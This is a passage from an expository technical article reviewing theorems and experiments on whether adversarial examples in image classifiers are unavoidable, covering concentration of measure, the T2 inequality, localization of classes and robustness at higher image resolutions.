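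The theorem about generated images applies to human vision too, since a person who labels images is a classifier. If images came from a smooth generator with very many latent variables, small changes would alter people's judgements of most images. Fawzi and colleagues therefore infer that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images do not come from a smooth, high-dimensional generator. Their own generators have only 100 latent variables, so the theorem's limits on the size of these changes are too large to conflict with robust human vision. A conflict could arise with many more latent variables, although the theorem limits the norm of a change, not its visibility.

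### Two other general results

In September 2018, a month before Dohmatob's paper appeared, *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved that concentration of measure makes classifiers vulnerable in any space with a notion of distance. It defines α(b) as the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set of probability at least one half. If a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), an attacker who can move inputs by b can reach an error from more than half of them.

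The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at least half of the probability lay farther than b from every error. All but at most α(b) of the probability would then lie within b of this safe half. Since the error rate exceeds α(b), some error would also lie within b of a safe input, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of the probability therefore lies within b of an error, so at most α(b₂) of the probability lies farther than b + b₂ from every error.

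This theorem covers data that fail the T2 inequality, such as lists of independent yes-or-no answers. The distance between two inputs is the number of features that differ. With 10,000 independent features and a 1% error rate, changing 304 features is enough to cause errors on 99% of inputs. The features can take any kind of value but must be independent, unlike neighbouring pixels.

Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same inequality to training data by treating each training example as one feature of the whole dataset. Suppose a deterministic learning method has a 1% chance of producing a bad classifier from 10,000 random examples. An attacker who sees the dataset and replaces at most 304 examples with other correctly labelled ones can raise that chance to 99%.

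For data on a cube, Shafahi and colleagues instead assume a limit on how densely the examples of a class are packed. Let U be the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution. If the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube's volume, then at least

1 − U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

of the class's examples are either misclassified already or vulnerable to a change of ℓ2 size ε. This guarantee requires no errors on the class, because the region with other labels fills at least half the cube whether or not any examples of the class lie there. A companion theorem covers attacks on a few features. For a uniform class with 3,072 features, it implies that changing 66 of them is enough for at least half of the examples.

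The guarantee weakens quickly if the class occupies a small part of the cube. If its 3,072 features are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, U is about 10²⁹⁸, and the formula gives no information until ε reaches 10.4, more than half the typical distance of 18 between two examples. The small volume does not affect Theorem 2, which gives a critical size of at most 0.97 for this class at 1% error but applies only if the classifier makes errors. Dohmatob claims to recover the results of Shafahi and colleagues by writing the uniform distribution on the cube as a Lipschitz image of a Gaussian. That argument does not extend to the other bounded densities that Shafahi and colleagues allow.

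### What was new in the general theorem

Dohmatob says that all the earlier impossibility results, including the one by Mahloujifar and colleagues, use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. This is inaccurate, because the theorem by Mahloujifar and colleagues works with any bound on α(b). The general step from concentration of measure to vulnerability was therefore not new.

Dohmatob added a condition on each class, the T2 inequality, that mathematicians had already verified for many families of distributions. One theorem therefore covers them all, with a single constant σ in place of a separate calculation for each. The theorem also gives a better limit when the attacker wants to fool the classifier on nearly all examples. For a class with 1% error, combining T2 with the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues shows that a change of 4.21σ is enough to fool the classifier on half of the examples,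 the same as in Theorem 2. For 99% of examples, their two-stage argument gives 8.42σ, while Theorem 2 gives 6.07σ.

### Random networks

A more recent proof, in Daniely's *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025), applies isoperimetry without any assumption about the data. It concerns convolutional networks with random weights, as they are before training. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position of its input. Daniely fixes one input and considers all the copies obtained by rotating the list of d values at each position, using the same rotation everywhere. The isoperimetric inequality applies to the group of these rotations.

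Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights in the opposite direction, and the random weights are equally likely in every orientation. The fixed input therefore behaves like a random choice among its rotated copies. If the network gives each of two labels to a noticeable share of the copies, almost every copy is close to inputs with each label. So with high probability over the weights, a small change to the original input alters its label.

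For example, suppose a network has 3,072 inputs and its first layer connects to all of them at once, which the definition of a convolutional layer permits. Suppose also that its activation functions are odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Changing the input by 23.5% of its norm is then enough for at least 99% of random choices of the weights. The guarantee is much weaker for colour photographs in a typical convolutional network, because d is the number of values at each position, which is only three.

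In Daniely's theorem, the probability is over the weights, not the data, so the theorem holds for any fixed input. Unlike Theorem 2, however, it does not cover trained networks.

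## Whether real images meet the theorem's condition

Theorem 2 implies vulnerability to small changes only if the images in a class satisfy the T2 inequality with a noise level σ that is small compared with the distances between them. Dohmatob proved that this condition holds for several mathematical families of distributions, but not for any collection of real images. Experiments on a few image datasets suggest that concentration of measure is too weak to explain why trained networks are so fragile.

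### One network on MNIST

Dohmatob trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits with 28 × 28 pixels (784 features) each. The network classified 98% of new digits correctly. As the permitted ℓ∞ change grew, its robust accuracy fell slowly at first, then steeply past a threshold, until it was no better than guessing. Because this curve resembles the one from the simulated data, Dohmatob suggests that MNIST may also be concentrated, but notes that confirming this would need a more extensive study.

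The curve is weak evidence, because Theorem 2 limits every classifier and the experiment shows only that one classifier did badly. Any network whose errors lie at a similar distance from most images will produce a curve of this shape, whatever caused the errors. Dohmatob also gives no estimate of σ for MNIST, so the observed threshold can't be compared with a predicted one. The prediction would also have to come from the ℓ∞ formula of Corollary 1, which is false in general.

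### How large σ must be

The T2 inequality itself sets a minimum for σ. For any direction in the space of images, let z be an image's coordinate along it, with mean m and standard deviation s within the class. Multiplying each image's probability by 1 + t(z − m), where t is a small positive number, reweights the class slightly.

1. The mean of z rises by ts², so W₂ between the reweighted class and the original is at least ts².
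2. The relative entropy is approximately t²s²/2, so the right-hand side of the T2 inequality is approximately σts.
3. The inequality therefore requires ts² ≤ σts, which means σ ≥ s.

The noise level is thus at least the standard deviation in the class's most variable direction, which can be large for photographs. Suppose the average brightness of the images in a class has a standard deviation of 10% of the brightness range. With 3,072 features, the standard deviation in the direction that brightens every feature equally is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. At 1% error, the critical size is then at least 16.8, equivalent to changing every feature by 30% of the range.

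Some classes of photographs may form separate clusters, in which case T2 fails for every σ. A class of seed pictures, for example, might include some of a single seed and others of a heap. If a few intermediate images connect the clusters, T2 may hold, but only with a large σ.

A class of this kind can still be vulnerable, because Theorem 2 also applies to each cluster separately. Suppose a class has two equal clusters, each with a small σ. A classifier that errs on 1% of the class must err on at least 1% of one cluster, so small changes can fool it on most of that cluster. A robust classifier therefore may not exist even when the class as a whole does not satisfy T2.

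### A distant error set for MNIST

Prescott and colleagues proved that, for a Gaussian wider in some directions than in others, the error set hardest to reach by ℓ2 changes is a half-space across the widest direction. Gilmer and colleagues had already tried this construction on MNIST. They found the direction in which the digits vary most and placed a flat boundary across it so that 1% of the training images lay beyond it. They then measured the half-space on test images and compared it with the errors of an ordinary convolutional network and of a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained on altered images.

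| Error set | Share of digits inside | Mean ℓ2 distance from a digit |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space across the most variable direction | 1% | 6.59 |
| Errors of Madry's network | 1.4% | about 5.0 |
| Errors of the ordinary network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Half-space across a direction with little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |

An attacker would have to switch about 43 pixels from black to white to cover a distance of 6.59, but only two to cover 1.3. The figure for Madry's network is probably somewhat too high, because an attack can miss the nearest error.

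At 1% error, Theorem 2 limits the mean distance to 4.29σ, so the first row implies that σ is at least 1.54 if T2 holds for all the digits taken together. σ would then be too large for the theorem to explain why the ordinary network's errors are only 1.3 away.

The last row shows how errors can be very rare yet very close to the digits. The digits hardly vary in that row's direction, so a boundary just outside their usual range is near all of them. On the sphere, every direction has the same variance, so the direction of the cut makes no difference. This helps explain why Gilmer and colleagues found trained networks close to the theoretical limit on the sphere but far from any possible limit on MNIST.

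### Searching for error sets that grow little

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched more widely in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. For a given error rate and size of change ε, they looked for the set whose ε-neighbourhood has the lowest probability, among sets with probability at least equal to the error rate. The probability outside that neighbourhood is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier with at least that error rate could have. They could not observe the distribution of images or examine every set, so they used samples and considered only sets of a simple form.

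For ℓ∞ changes, they reasoned that a good error set should avoid dense groups of similar images, because the neighbourhood of a set containing part of such a group would quickly spread through the rest. They took the training images with the closest neighbours, divided them into clusters and enclosed each cluster in a box. The error set was everything outside the boxes, and they measured its growth on new images. They proved that the best estimate of this form approaches the true value as the numbers of boxes and images increase together, but their clustering method does not always find the best boxes.

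Prescott and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, searched half-spaces instead. A half-space is hard to reach by ℓ∞ changes if the images vary widely across its boundary and the sum of its absolute weights is small. They therefore started from the directions of greatest variation and raised the weights to various powers, which can shift the emphasis to fewer features. The method gave 84.18% on Gaussian data, where the correct answer was 84.13%.

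The table compares both kinds of error set with Madry's networks, one for each dataset. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

| Data and ℓ∞ size | Error set | Error rate | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry's network | 12.7% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Outside 40 boxes | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Half-space | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Madry's network | 1.2% | 10.7% |
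| MNIST, 0.3 | Outside 10 boxes | 1.35% | 8.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Half-space | 1.25% | 1.75% |

Madry's MNIST network was not close to the limit, although the search over boxes had suggested it was. The search over half-spaces found a set with about the same error rate but only a sixth of the robust error. Apart from sampling error, such searches can only underestimate the best possible robust accuracy, because they may miss sets that grow even less.

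The results for ℓ2 changes, which Theorem 2 covers directly, are similar. On MNIST, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set that grows from 1.08% to 2.12% when ε is 1.5. The best robust network they cite for this setting had 1% error and 20% robust error.

These estimates pool all the classes, whereas Theorem 2 concerns one class at a time, but they still imply that at least one class is not concentrated for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a half-space that contains 5.2% of all images contains at least 5.2% of some class. The half-space's neighbourhood contains 6.3% of all images and so at most 63% of that class, which leaves at least 37% of the class outside the neighbourhood.

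To turn the half-space from a robust error set into a robust classifier, someone would have to label every image outside it correctly and every image inside it incorrectly. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that learning such a classifier may be much harder than finding the set, or even infeasible. They also count an attack as successful only if the prediction differs from the true label of the altered image, so their estimates leave out any difficulty that arises where true classes lie close together. The results are strong evidence against concentration of measure as the main cause of these networks' fragility, but other obstacles to robustness may remain.

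### Errors on ambiguous images

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the most robust error sets look nothing like the mistakes of real classifiers. They prove that for two round Gaussian classes of equal size, the most robust error set for the pooled data is a half-space on the far side of one class. Any sensible classifier gets those examples right and makes its mistakes near the boundary between the classes.

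To find more realistic sets, they used CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels that people gave to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They define an image's label uncertainty as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any one other label).

If 70% of people choose the official label "cat" and 30% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.6. It is zero if everyone chooses the official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. Among the images that leading robust networks misclassified, the average uncertainty was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all test images.

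Zhang and Evans then searched only among error sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and an error rate of 8%, they estimated the highest possible robust accuracy at 82%, compared with 90% when they ignored the labels. The best network in their 2021 comparison reached 66% at about the same error rate. The true limit could be higher than the estimated 82%, because a better search might find a suitable set that grows less.

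Even with this restriction, a gap of 16 percentage points remained. In a separate test, Zhang and Evans let a robust network decline to classify the most ambiguous 2% of images. Its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%, so most of its failures under attack were on other images.

### Localization

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask how much volume a class occupies. A class is localized if most of its probability lies in a region whose volume is exponentially small in the number of features. Pal and colleagues call this property "concentration", but it differs from concentration of measure.

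They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized. An example is safe from every ℓ2 change of size ε only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. The safe examples therefore lie in what remains after removing a layer of thickness ε from the region's edge. If all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, the remainder has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume, where n is the number of features. With 3,072 features and ε = 0.01, that is about 4 parts in 100 trillion.

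This requirement is weaker than it sounds. Reducing the range of each of 3,072 features by 1% hardly changes the data, but it shrinks the volume of a cube by a factor of about 10^13.

Localization leaves room for the classes to be far apart, but it does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on separation. Suppose each class has a set that contains all but a share δ of its examples, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. When the sets are more than 2ε apart, this classifier gives each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set.

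The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues satisfy both conditions, because they have zero volume and lie well apart, but measure still concentrates on each sphere. A localized class can therefore also satisfy the T2 inequality with a small σ, and a classifier must then have an extremely low error rate to be robust.

Localization does undercut the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which gives a useful limit on robustness only if the density of a class is not too high. Pal and colleagues construct an example on a sphere in which one class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class is unbounded, so the sphere version of the theorem gives no information. Yet a flat cut separates the classes, and a change of 0.01 moves only a tenth of the first class across it. In high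 dimensions, almost all of the second class is much farther from the cut.

### Images at higher resolution

Most of these experiments used very small images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examined the same pictures at several resolutions. Their datasets include VegSeed, with photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 kinds of dish; and ResynthDB, with images from ten generators that the classifier has to tell apart.

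They estimated the volume of each class by enclosing its images in a box aligned with the directions in which they vary. Their measure of localization is

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

The box's typical side length, measured as a geometric mean, is e^(−λ) times the brightness range. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side fell from 45% of the range to 5%. The other two datasets showed the same trend.

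This makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues uninformative, even with λ = 0.80, until the mean squared change to each value approaches 0.25. A change that large alters a typical value by half the brightness range, whereas the changes that fooled real networks had mean squares of 0.001 or less.

The volume estimates are rough. An image of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 features, and a box in that many dimensions has zero volume unless the sample contains more than 27,648 images. VegSeed has only 300 per class, so the researchers made 100 variants of each photograph by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. The size of the box in most directions reflects these alterations more than differences between photographs.

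At the highest resolution, the sample was also barely larger than the number of features, which makes the box too thin in many directions. For Gaussian data, this effect alone would raise λ by about 0.4 between the lowest and highest resolutions, compared with the observed rise of 2.1. Localization is probably still real, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked 192 networks, covering four designs, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and the three datasets. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change enough to fool it on 90% of the images it classified correctly. The table gives this figure at the lowest and highest resolutions, with the corresponding ℓ2 size in brackets. One network in the table uses CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. The other rows show the most robust network at each resolution.

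| Data and network | 64 × 64 pixels | 400 × 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, CLIP without a defence | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ (0.15) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ (0.29) |
| VegSeed, most robust | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ (2.9) | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ (4.6) |
| Food-30, most robust | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ (2.0) | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ (5.2) |
| ResynthDB, most robust | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ (0.93) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ (1.2) |

Attacks generally became easier at higher resolution, in the sense that they needed a smaller change per pixel value. The total ℓ2 change grew, but by less than the distances between images. The ℓ2 distances between the same pictures are about six times as large at 400 × 400 pixels as at 64 × 64, because each image has 39 times as many values.

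Theorem 2 does not predict this trend. Enlarging images by copying each pixel into a block of b × b pixels multiplies every ℓ2 distance by b, and σ with it, so the critical size stays the same when measured as a mean squared change. Real photographs gain detail at higher resolution, but broad variation, such as in overall brightness, still makes the minimum value of σ grow in proportion to the distances.

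The CLIP encoder resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so a larger network input cannot explain why it became easier to fool as the original resolution increased. An attacker who alters a 64 × 64 image controls only 12,288 values, which the resizing spreads over 150,528. At higher resolutions, the attacker can produce finer patterns in the resized image.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the design of neural networks. The effect was strongest on ResynthDB, where they suggest the classifier has to rely on weaker cues. They did not measure the separation between classes, which they consider generally intractable for real images, so their results do not show whether a robust classifier exists for these datasets.

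It is also unclear whether nearby errors became more common or merely easier to find. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) treats these as separate questions in a general mathematical framework. The attacks on the 192 networks give only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, so they cannot fully distinguish the two possibilities.
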